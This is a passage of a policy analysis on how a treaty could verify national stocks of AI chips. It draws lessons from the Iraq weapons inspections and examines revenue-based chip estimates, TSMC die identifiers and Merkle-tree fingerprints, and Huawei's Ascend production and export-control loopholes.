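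The inspectors had reason to be suspicious. Before 1995 they had often taken Iraq's declarations at face value, and UNSCOM (1995) reported to the Council that it had to revise some of its earlier assessments. The inspectors learned to demand proof, and after that almost any gap could look like further deception.

The Washington Institute, an American think tank, went further. It acknowledged that nobody could draw up a precise balance, but still wrote of what Iraq "is concealing". It listed components for three nuclear weapons, based on information that UNSCOM had received. But the IAEA (2003), which was responsible for the nuclear inspections, reported that there had been no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues at the end of 1998.

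Even the word "balance" could mislead. Britain's Iraq Inquiry reports a "material balance" of around 4,000 tons of chemical ingredients. This was the amount Iraq said it had in January 1991, and UNSCOM had accounted for nearly three quarters of it. But the figure comes right after a list of unaccounted-for munitions, so a reader could easily think that all 4,000 tons were missing.

The arguments for war included the United States' own intelligence as well as the gaps. That month, the Congressional Research Service (2003) wrote that Council members seemed to agree that Iraq had not cooperated fully, but disagreed over whether to continue inspections or go to war. Better wording from the inspectors might not have changed anyone's mind.

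### Who has to explain a gap

In August 1998 Iraq argued that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, because the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for full disclosure and UNSCOM responsible for checking it. UNSCOM added that reversing these duties would create a high risk of serious error, since Iraq controlled access to the most important information.

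Some of Iraq's explanations failed when inspectors tested them. Iraq said it had lost 550 shells filled with mustard agent, and that nobody needed to account for them because the agent would have decayed. Inspectors then found a dozen such shells at an old storage site, and the mustard was 94 to 97% pure.

A state that has destroyed both its weapons and its records may be unable to prove that the weapons are gone. UNMOVIC asked Iraq to present any remaining anthrax or provide evidence of its destruction, and Iraq may have been unable to do either. For each issue, UNMOVIC listed what Iraq could do to resolve it, so that nobody could keep raising the standard, but it admitted that a complete list was often hard to write. Where an issue proved impossible to resolve, it suggested that stronger monitoring might provide some confidence instead.

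A chip treaty could build on that suggestion by requiring the state to explain any gap. If the state failed to do so, the treaty body would call the declaration unverified, which could trigger consequences agreed in advance, such as more inspections or a pause in chip imports. The body would need some evidence of the chips themselves to say that the state had hidden them.

The treaty body would also have to word its public statements carefully. UNSCOM (1996) told the Council that "relatively minor, but highly significant, quantities remain unaccounted for", without indicating how likely it was that the items existed. Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, was clearer. In February 2003 he warned against jumping to the conclusion that unaccounted-for items existed, though he did not rule it out. In March he called above all for credible accounts of the items, or for the items themselves "if they exist".

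In the earlier example of a 15,000-chip gap, the treaty body could publish the expected and declared totals and the likely error in each. It could add the state's explanation, what inspectors had done to test it, and what evidence would settle the matter. If it had no evidence that the 15,000 chips still existed, it should say so in the same sentence as the number. It should be wary of announcing how powerful an AI model the chips could train, because people will remember that figure and forget the doubt, as they did with the number of litres of anthrax Iraq might have had.

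### Watching the destruction

Most of these arguments would never have arisen if Iraq had let inspectors watch it destroy its weapons. The 48 missiles destroyed in front of UNSCOM needed no further investigation, but the 85 that Iraq destroyed alone required excavations and laboratory tests five or six years later. Other items left even less evidence. Iraq said it had melted 15,000 empty rockets, and showed inspectors metal ingots that could have come from anything. It also said it had poured 1.5 tonnes of VX onto the ground. Tests there found traces of VX but could not show how much had been poured.

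In February 2003 Iraq began digging again at the firing range where it said it had blown up 157 biological bombs. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix called the work a significant effort to clear up a major uncertainty. By 3 March Iraq had recovered eight whole bombs, 94 base plates and over 250 fragments. But the base plates of biological and chemical bombs were indistinguishable, so UNMOVIC doubted that the dig could settle the question.

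Inspectors who supervise destruction also need to verify what is being destroyed. When UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the remaining growth medium in 1996, so many drums had been opened or mislabelled that it could only put the amount of peptone at between 200 and 470 kg. Inspectors watching chips being shredded would likewise have to test a sample first, because otherwise a state could hand over broken chips and keep the working ones.

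## Counting chips at the foundry from TSMC and Nvidia data

UNSCOM's best result in Iraq came from a supplier that handed over its delivery data. For AI chips, the most useful supplier would be TSMC, which fabricates almost all the advanced ones. TSMC doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, so outsiders have to estimate the number from what the chip companies earn or from the materials the chips require.

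### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but rarely discloses how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by splitting that revenue between chip models and dividing each model's share by its estimated average price. It bases the split mostly on what Nvidia's executives say when they present the results. Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2025 fiscal year was $102.3 billion. If, for example, $10 billion of that came from H100s at an average of $28,000 each, Nvidia sold about 357,000 of them.

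The price is probably the weakest part of this calculation. Nvidia no longer seems to publish list prices for its best AI chips, and large buyers get discounts. For 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the later H200. At those prices, $10 billion in revenue could mean 312,500 to 400,000 chips. Some of the revenue comes from complete servers. By one estimate, a server costs 38% more than the eight H100s inside it, so an analyst who divided server revenue by the price of a bare chip would count too many chips. Because of these uncertainties, most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span about a factor of two.

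Outsiders could check the method against Jensen Huang's shipment figures for Blackwell and the older Hopper generation, which run through October 2025 and exclude China. The table lists his six million Blackwell dies as three million chips.

| Generation | Nvidia's figure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% too low |
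| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | 2% too low |

The total is close only because the two errors nearly cancel. A separate chip balance for each generation would have overcounted Hopper by 300,000 chips and undercounted Blackwell by 460,000. Epoch AI thinks it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell.

The Hopper comparison is also not a fair test, because Epoch AI adjusted the prices in its model in light of Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips brought in about $126 billion. That would buy 5 million chips at $25,000 each, the average price Huang's figures imply, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Huang disclosed 4 million. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a software bug that had made its prices too high, found that its Hopper count then exceeded Nvidia's, and raised its price assumptions to compensate. This is a sensible way to get the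 best estimate, but it leaves the Blackwell figures as the only real test of the method.

Amazon designs its own AI chip, Trainium2. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 2.5 million existed. It used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two large data centres held roughly a million, then allowed for chips elsewhere. A month later, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI had warned that it was least confident in its Trainium figures, but an inspector who relied on them would have suspected Amazon of hiding 1.1 million chips, or some 730,000 H100-equivalents at about 1.5 Trainium2s to one H100.

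An estimate of computing capacity can also be badly wrong even when the chip count is roughly right. After consulting experts in January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about which TPU models Google had been buying, and when. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their total computing capacity rose by 36%, because it now assumed that more of them were recent models.

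### How many chips the world has

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. The difference comes from assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. If that delay is right, a fifth of the AI computing capacity ever sold was in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, without anyone hiding it.

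There doesn't seem to be a newer published total. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total has grown at the same rate, it reached roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s, in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. At that rate of growth in the total, a count one month out of date is about 8% too low.

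Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock. A 10% error in the world total would be about three times the smuggled amount, so nobody could have discovered the smuggling by subtracting the known chips from the total. Epoch AI worked from indictments and investigative reporting instead.

### Counting what goes into the chips

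The other way to estimate output is to start from the inputs. For logic wafers, the calculation is:

Chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 dies each. If 70% of the dies work, it makes 420,000 good ones. If each chip needs one die and packaging succeeds 97% of the time, those dies become 407,400 finished chips. If each chip needs two dies, as Blackwell does, the total is half that.

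The die yield matters most. According to Epoch AI, it is typically between 50% and 85% in the most advanced processes, and it is lower for large dies than for small ones because each large die is more likely to contain a defect.

| Dies that work | Finished chips from 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 291,000 |
| 60% | 349,200 |
| 70% | 407,400 |
| 85% | 494,700 |

A factory that achieved a 70% yield and reported 60% could hide 58,200 chips. But if each chip carried six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the memory makers' records should show about 350,000 extra stacks.

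TSMC doesn't publish its number of wafers either, but it reports its revenue from each manufacturing process. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned about $8 billion from wafers made with its 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI divides that by an estimated price of $20,000 per wafer to get 400,000 wafers, which is close to the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000. Earlier in the year the two estimates differed by as much as 13%.

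The wafer total sets only a loose upper limit on the number of AI chips, though, because most advanced wafers go into other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity for their AI chips in 2025. Apple alone probably used more of the 3-nanometre wafers than they did. A secret order for AI dies could be hidden among orders for phone chips.

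Packaging and memory set much tighter limits. The same four companies used about 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in 2025 and about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value. If someone had secretly used all the remaining packaging capacity for similar chips, world output would have been about 15% higher than the estimate. The remaining memory would have been enough for only about 11% more. These limits are rough because TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' year-end figures and assumes steady growth in between.

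### Delays and unsold stock

Inputs are also produced weeks before the chips are sold. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer is ready about ten weeks before the finished chip goes to a customer, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before. In an earlier analysis of the same supply chain, Epoch AI assumed 16 weeks for logic. Spending on logic wafers for these companies' AI chips rose from $3.1 billion in 2024 to $7 billion in 2025. With production growing that fast, a six-week error in the delay would change a prediction of chip sales by about 10%.

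Some chips also remain unsold for months. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. Those chips would appear in TSMC's output but not in Nvidia's sales. A treaty body calculating a country's imports from production figures would have to subtract unsold stock first.

Company accounts value unsold chips at what they cost to make, so dividing that value by the selling price undercounts the chips. In April 2025, when the United States blocked exports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 stock. Each chip cost about $3,000 to make, so the write-off covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Dividing by the selling price of about $12,000 would give fewer than 160,000.

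### How well the two routes agree

The estimates from sales and from inputs are compatible, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Epoch AI calculates the inputs from its own sales estimates, so any error in those carries over. The comparison would expose an estimate that was much too high, because the chips would have needed more packaging or memory than the world produced. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI puts the probability that the chips needed more than world production at about zero for packaging and 5% for memory. The comparison would miss an estimate that was too low, because the only effect would be to leave more capacity unexplained.

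Outside analysts provide a better check, and the agreement is closer for Nvidia than for Google's TPUs. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. For TPUs, JP Morgan's estimate was 70,000 and Epoch AI's was 51,000. JP Morgan counts everything Broadcom ordered, which may include chips for Meta. It doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference this explains.

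At least once, unexplained memory in the public data has reflected a real stockpile. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not assign about 36% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, worth $2.65 billion, to any of the four companies. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect at the end of December, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about seven million stacks that month. In the next quarter, the unexplained share fell to 15%. This is encouraging, but the stockpile was huge, and without the news reports it would have been hard to distinguish from an error in the model.

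### A number burned into each die

The factory's operators don't need most of these assumptions, because they can count wafers as they come off the line and record which dies pass each test. Naci Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC also has a list with a permanent identifier for every die.

The industry-standard identifier is the Electronic Chip ID, which the engineering body IEEE included in a 2013 standard. It typically records the production lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. The factory writes it during the first electrical test, before packaging, by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon.

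To read the number, an inspector connects an adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board. The inspector needs access to the board but doesn't have to open the chip's package. This should make it harder to fool inspectors with dummy servers and copied labels, which prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. A determined cheat might still build a cheap circuit that returns a copied number, so inspectors would also want to see the chip run a computation.

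The identifier is hard to alter because a blown fuse can't be restored. If an intact fuse stands for 0 and a blown one for 1, someone could turn 100 into 101, but not into 011. Cankaya concludes that an attacker could corrupt an identifier but couldn't freely choose the new number. But 100 is 4 in binary and 101 is 5, so blowing one more fuse could still make a die look like its neighbour on the wafer, unless the format includes a check code or the factory has disabled further changes.

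To restore a fuse, an attacker would have to open the package, rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam and reseal the chip. Laboratories can look for signs of repackaging. Cankaya thinks they could also detect traces of the acid used to open the package, though he has found no published work that demonstrates this. Hiding thousands of chips would probably be easier than renumbering them.

Cankaya's evidence is weaker than the title of his article implies. The standard and the tools for reading the identifiers exist, but he cites no statement from TSMC that its AI chips carry them or that it has kept the list. He infers both because a factory needs some such system to trace faults, and he would be surprised if TSMC had none. His inference seems very likely to be right, but it is less clear how long TSMC keeps the records, whether they show which dies went into which package, and whether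 the chip designer holds some of them instead. Treaty negotiators would need to ask TSMC and its customers.

### A fingerprint of the list

Cankaya worries that someone could tamper with the list. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about its newest process. Investigators found that they had taken more than 1,000 photos of confidential images on TSMC's screens. Cankaya reasons that an insider could also change the production records to help smugglers hide which chips they had diverted. He proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list as soon as possible, so that anyone could detect a later change.

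The fingerprint relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of characters. The same data always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can find other data that produces the same string.

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose the list has four chips, A, B, C and D. TSMC hashes each entry, then hashes A's and B's strings together and C's and D's strings together. Finally, it hashes those two results to get a single string, called the root. If someone later edits D's entry, D's string changes, and so do the combined string for C and D and the root. TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, without revealing the size of the batch. Public logs of website security certificates already use this structure and have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since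 2013.

With a Merkle tree, TSMC could also prove that one chip is on the list without showing the rest. For chip D, it would give the inspector D's entry, C's string and the combined string for A and B. The inspector could then recalculate the root and compare it with the published one. For a list of a million chips, the proof needs only about 20 strings. TSMC should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Identifiers follow a predictable pattern, so an inspector who received C's string could otherwise guess identifiers and hash them until one matched.

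Cankaya says all this would cost practically nothing. That is true of the computing, but TSMC might hesitate because publishing a root would confirm to every court and government that the list exists, and some of them would ask to see it.

Cankaya also argues that with a record from TSMC, the United States and China would not have to trust each other's accounts. The Chinese government might not regard a Taiwanese company with large American customers as neutral. But the government could be sure that nobody had changed the list since its fingerprint was published, which is why Cankaya wants the fingerprint published before a dispute begins.

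### What the fingerprint can't prove

A valid fingerprint doesn't show that the list was complete. The fingerprint would be just as valid if an employee had deleted 5,000 chips from the list the day before publication, or if the factory had never entered them. Cankaya considers this scenario contrived, because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. That answer is reasonable for chips made years ago, but weaker for chips made after treaty talks have begun, when a government might well want some to go unrecorded.

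The identifiers would help expose gaps. If a wafer has 60 positions and the list has only 59 entries for it, a die is missing. To avoid this, a cheat would have to leave out whole wafers or lots, which inspectors could look for by comparing the list with machine logs and purchases of blank wafers. Inspectors could also check the list for chips that turn up elsewhere, such as those customs officers seize from smugglers. A single genuine TSMC chip missing from the list would prove that the list was incomplete.

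The list also doesn't show where the chips went, as Cankaya acknowledges. He cites a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which each company that handles a chip cryptographically signs the chip's identifier before passing the chip on, so that the signatures form a chain of custody. Distributors and resellers would have to cooperate, as well as TSMC.

Still, a list of identifiers would be far more useful than a total. Suppose the list covered the 407,400 chips from the earlier example, and inspectors read the identifiers of 390,000 at declared sites around the world. The other 17,400 are only 4% of the total, so an estimate based on revenue would not reveal them. With the list, inspectors would know which chips to ask about, and Nvidia's sales records could show who bought them.

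### Dies that never became chips

The raw list could be very misleading if someone simply counted the entries. The factory writes the identifiers during the test that shows which dies work, so the list may include the failures. In the example, 10,000 wafers carry 600,000 dies but yield only 407,400 chips, so an inspector who treated every entry as a chip would overcount by 47%. The list has to record what happened to each die:

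| Outcome | Dies |
|---|---|
| Failed the first test | 180,000 |
| Lost in packaging | 12,600 |
| Became finished chips | 407,400 |
| Total | 600,000 |

Chip designers commonly switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest as a weaker model, so it isn't always obvious which dies have failed. A die that isn't good enough for the best model might still make a chip that the treaty covers, so the list would need to show which model each die became. If the factory recorded a working die as scrap and secretly sold it, the identifier would reveal this only if an inspector read it, so inspectors would still need to check the scrap.

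Rejected packages need the same treatment. When packaging fails, the manufacturer usually has to discard the attached die and memory too, even if they worked before. The 12,600 rejects in the example are only 3% of the packages, but if the factory had falsely reported working packages as rejects, they could account for most of the 15,000 chips missing from the state's declaration in the first example. A high rejection rate can also have an innocent cause. Blackwell's new packaging process had low yields at first, and Epoch AI notes that the problem was over by late 2024, after a change to one of the masks, the stencils used to print the circuits.

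### Trade secrets

TSMC and its customers have commercial reasons to keep these records private. A factory's yield shows how good its process is and roughly what each chip costs to make. A designer's orders show how many chips it expects to sell, months before its rivals would otherwise know. Component prices are sensitive too, because customers negotiate different terms.

The published root would reveal none of this, but checking the list would. An inspector who sees that 10,000 wafers with 600,000 dies became 407,400 chips can calculate a combined yield of 68%. The inspector needs both the number of wafers and the amount of scrap to check the number of chips, so somebody outside TSMC has to see the yield. Accredited auditors like those suggested for export filings could check the list and publish only the number of finished chips of each model. TSMC might accept that more readily if the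 figures covered a whole year and were published after some delay.

Totals for finished chips appear to be less sensitive, since both Nvidia and Amazon have published some voluntarily. Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips by 44% because of a single figure from Amazon. Requiring every designer to publish its annual output of each model would therefore greatly improve the public count, even before anyone audited TSMC. An audit would still be necessary to catch a designer that lied. It would cover only chips that TSMC made, not those from Chinese factories, and it would show only the customer named on the order, who might be buying for someone else.

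## Huawei's chips and the limits of foundry records

At least once, the customer named on TSMC's orders was a front for another buyer, and the orders were large. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, which had been due to make its Ascend AI chips. Four years later, TSMC's dies were found in Huawei's products. Huawei also gets Ascend dies from Chinese factories. In that case the customer is known, but nobody outside China has a record of how many dies the factories make.

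### Dies ordered in another name

Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, had taken apart at least one of Huawei's best AI accelerators and found an Ascend 910B chip made by TSMC. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, citing Reuters, the chip reportedly matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments.

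Estimates of the number of dies differ by almost a million. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. It explains that Huawei's better chip, the 910C, combines two of these dies. About 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, so 2 million dies would make 750,000 910Cs. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put the number of dies at more than 2.9 million, enough for nearly 1.1 million 910Cs.

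TSMC's records should contain the exact number of dies. But a treaty body that relied on those records before October 2024 would have attributed the dies to Sophgo, and it might not have counted them as AI chips, because a front company has a strong incentive to understate what a chip can do.

For a balance covering all of China, recording a die in the wrong category is a more serious error than recording the wrong company. TSMC shipped the dies to China, and Sophgo and Huawei are both Chinese, so confusing the two companies doesn't change the national total, but a die in the wrong category is left out of it. If the front company had been in Singapore and had quietly passed the dies on, the records would also have shown the wrong country.

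Opening one accelerator was enough to show that the customer records were false, but it couldn't show how many other dies had taken the same route. The samples from North Korea's gloveboxes had the same limitation. If inspectors could read a die's identifier and look it up in TSMC's list, they could identify the order it came from and every other die in that order.

### What the foundry rule requires

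In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, added 16 Chinese and Singaporean entities to its trade blacklist and issued a regulation known as the foundry due-diligence rule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries had found it hard to spot a false order. Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors, but chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Some contracts also forbade the foundry to look at the design file, and even with the file it can be hard to tell how fast a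 chip will be.

The rule therefore relies on things that a foundry can check. It presumes that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or finer process is a controlled AI chip for data centres, which the foundry can't export anywhere without a licence. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that a designer vetted by BIS or an approved packaging company can overcome this presumption by attesting to the chip's performance. The foundry can do so itself if it packages the chip. The transistor limit also fell to between 30 and 40 billion, depending on the year of export and whether the chip has HBM.

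Designers that BIS hasn't yet approved can have provisional "authorized" status if they are in Taiwan or a close American ally and aren't headquartered in China. The foundry must fill in a vetting form for them and send BIS reports, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff says are quarterly.

For over a year it was unclear whether anyone would enforce the foundry rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, to which the foundry rule refers. BIS still treated the foundry rule as in effect in April 2026, when its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until 31 December to apply for approval. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, also considered the rule in effect in mid-2026. But a letter to BIS dated 17 July, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), called a related loophole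 "open today". In August the chairman of a House committee asked BIS to make clear that the rule stood (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November there have been fewer ways to overcome the presumption under the rule, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Before that date, TSMC could test certain Chinese designs itself and accept those below the limits. It has now halted the affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a licence, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC has also told staff to look harder at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries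 abroad. One of Reuters' sources said some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the change.

A treaty could usefully classify chips as the rule does. If the treaty defined AI chips by manufacturing process, transistor count and HBM, a foundry could sort its output without relying on the customer's performance claims. This definition would also cover some phone and laptop processors, which someone would then have to exclude.

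The rule does less to address false customers, because an attestation is still a statement by a company that may want to lie. CSIS warns that an approved designer could be tempted to act as a pass-through for Huawei. The foundry's reports go to BIS, so other governments would have to rely on the American government's account of what they contain. To test the customer records, a treaty body would need to pick some orders at random and trace the chips to finished products.

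### Estimating a factory's output from outside

Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer is SMIC, China's leading foundry. Outsiders don't have its order books, so they try to estimate its output from what goes into the factory.

Chipmaking machines are the easiest input to trace because many come from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei itself spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. A treaty body could therefore use foreign toolmakers' sales records to work out an upper limit on how many wafers China can process. But Chinese companies have stockpiled tools ahead of export controls, some restricted tools may have arrived through third countries, and a Huawei-linked company now makes its own tools.

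Even a good figure for wafers leaves most of the question open. In March 2025 CSIS reported that SMIC could process 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, with about 20% of the dies working. Six months later, Patel and colleagues gave 45,000 wafers a month by the end of the year as a conservative estimate for 7 nanometres and below. Suppose that each wafer has room for 60 Ascend dies and 75% of finished 910Cs survive packaging. A year's output would then be:

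| Wafers a month | Dies that work | 910Cs if every wafer is for Ascend | 910Cs if a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20% | 1.08 million | 108,000 |
| 45,000 | 20% | 2.43 million | 243,000 |
| 45,000 | 40% | 4.86 million | 486,000 |

The highest figure is 45 times the lowest, mostly because they use different values for the share of wafers that SMIC gives to Ascend. SMIC also makes phone processors, which are smaller and so have better yields. Patel and colleagues think Ascend's share is fairly low but could change quickly. They also believe that Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to have TSMC make server processors and networking chips. Those aren't AI chips, but each one that TSMC makes frees some of SMIC's capacity for Ascends.

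### Estimates that differ by half

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering gives an expected figure of 400,000, about half as many. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that covers only the 910C and implies a similar disagreement.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
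|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs from Chinese-made memory |
| Semiconductor Engineering | 400,000 Ascends | Over 1 million Ascends planned |
| IEEE ComSoc | About 300,000 910Cs | About 600,000 910Cs planned |

Patel and colleagues also mention a reported figure of 200,000, which they consider far too low. These are all forecasts or plans, so some of the disagreement may be about what Huawei would do in the rest of the year. But they differ even on whether output would rise or fall in 2026.

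Suppose China declared that Huawei had made 500,000 Ascends in 2025. That would be 305,000 fewer than the highest estimate and 100,000 more than Semiconductor Engineering's, but neither difference would give an inspector a good reason to accuse anyone.

It is also hard to infer SMIC's output from the number of finished Ascends. On Patel and colleagues' figures, the chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contain roughly 2 to 2.2 million dies. If 25% of dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed 2.6 to 3 million, and it had 2.9 million from TSMC. So SMIC could have contributed almost nothing to those shipments, or it could have made many dies that are still in storage. Patel and colleagues think SMIC was making more than Huawei could use.

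A chip balance would need a separate line for such dies. If the treaty body counted only finished chips, a state could hold a million dies in a warehouse without declaring them. If it counted TSMC's dies as imports and the 910Cs made from them as domestic production, it would count the same silicon twice.

### Memory as the limit

The reason for the surplus is that Huawei ran short of high-bandwidth memory. Until recently almost all of this memory came from abroad, so it gives outsiders a better handle on production than wafers do. The calculation is:

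Chips = memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which implies about eight stacks per chip. About 7 million came from Samsung in the December 2024 rush before American export controls took effect. At that rate, the Samsung stacks are enough for 875,000 chips. If 70% of those chips still worked after packaging, Huawei would have about 612,000.

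The number of stacks affects the total much more than the yield does. If the yield were 75%, the total would rise to 656,000. If Huawei could use all 13 million stacks, the total would rise to 1.14 million, even at a 70% yield. Patel and colleagues' figure of 1.6 million seems to assume no packaging failures. Other Chinese designers want the same memory, so Huawei may not get all of it.

The calculation is more useful in reverse, to test a state's declaration. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which would require nearly 6.9 million memory stacks at a 70% yield. Patel and colleagues expected China's own memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million that year and stocks of foreign-made stacks to run out by the end of 2025. If China declared 600,000 new 910Cs, a treaty body would want to know where the other 4.9 million stacks had come from. They might have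 come from an old stockpile, smuggling, or higher output at CXMT than forecast.

Memory is also bought through false customers. Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million memory stacks that Samsung alone sent directly to China, and report that other companies then shipped non-functional chips with working memory attached. In those cases, Samsung's books would show a sale to an intermediary and the customs entry would show a chip, so neither would record memory going to Huawei.

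### Opening the finished chips

Teardowns can show where a chip's parts came from. Notebookcheck, a hardware news site, describes a teardown of a Huawei 910C that contained dies from TSMC and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. So far companies have opened only a few devices, which is enough to identify a supplier but not to estimate any company's output.

A proper random sample of Ascend chips would allow an estimate of SMIC's output that didn't rely on SMIC's records. Suppose TSMC's records confirmed that Huawei got 2.9 million dies, and inspectors examined 100 dies from Ascends chosen at random and found that 70 came from TSMC. If Huawei had used up its TSMC dies, the remaining 30% would correspond to about 1.2 million dies from SMIC. With a sample of 100, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.9 million, and a larger sample would narrow that range. The method would fail if the state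 kept hidden chips out of the sample and those chips came mostly from SMIC, as a state that was cheating carefully would arrange.

It would also work only for chips made while Huawei was using dies from both foundries. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

### Inspecting the factory

Inspectors inside SMIC could measure the share of wafers that go to Ascend, which is the least certain estimate in these calculations. Each chip design is printed with its own set of masks, and the factory's logs should show which masks it used for each lot of wafers. Inspectors could count the Ascend lots, compare them with the test results, and check the rejected dies. They could also count the dies waiting for memory, which nobody can do from outside.

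Inspectors would also see much that China has reason to protect, even if it isn't cheating. The yield would show how badly export controls are hurting the factory. The logs would cover other customers' chips, possibly including military ones. The machines would show which foreign suppliers had sold to SMIC and perhaps which had broken the law, and Washington could use that information to tighten its controls. South Africa refused to name its uranium suppliers even while cooperating with inspectors, and China would have a stronger motive for secrecy. China seems unlikely to open its factories under a treaty unless the United States agrees not to use what inspectors learn for its export controls.

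A less intrusive option is to put the inspectors in the packaging plants. They could count memory stacks going in and finished chips coming out without seeing how SMIC prints its wafers. They would learn the packaging yield, but not the die yield, which is more sensitive. But they would miss the stored dies and any chips packaged at an undeclared plant.

Undeclared factories are a concern because even perfect access to SMIC would be of little use if the extra Ascend chips were made elsewhere. Patel and colleagues describe a network of factories that they believe Huawei owns and operates, with a growing number of shell companies around them. They cite reports that these factories could together outproduce SMIC by 2026.

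A chip balance is therefore weakest where the state being checked also keeps the production records. For the Ascends of 2024 and 2025, a treaty body could at least ask TSMC about the dies and Samsung about the memory. American export controls are removing that option, because Chinese designers turned away by TSMC have more reason to use Chinese factories. Once CXMT can supply the memory as well, all the main production records will be in China. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with the memory it was likely to have, and that it could make more than 5 million if it had enough memory. A treaty body that couldn't check CXMT's output would have little basis for choosing between the two forecasts.

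## Megaspeed's shipments and the chips its supplier could find

When chips come from abroad, foreign records can supply the import figure, but finding the chips afterwards is harder. The best-documented attempt so far involved Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that buys servers containing Nvidia chips, installs them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. American officials suspect that some of the chips themselves went to China, which Megaspeed categorically denies.

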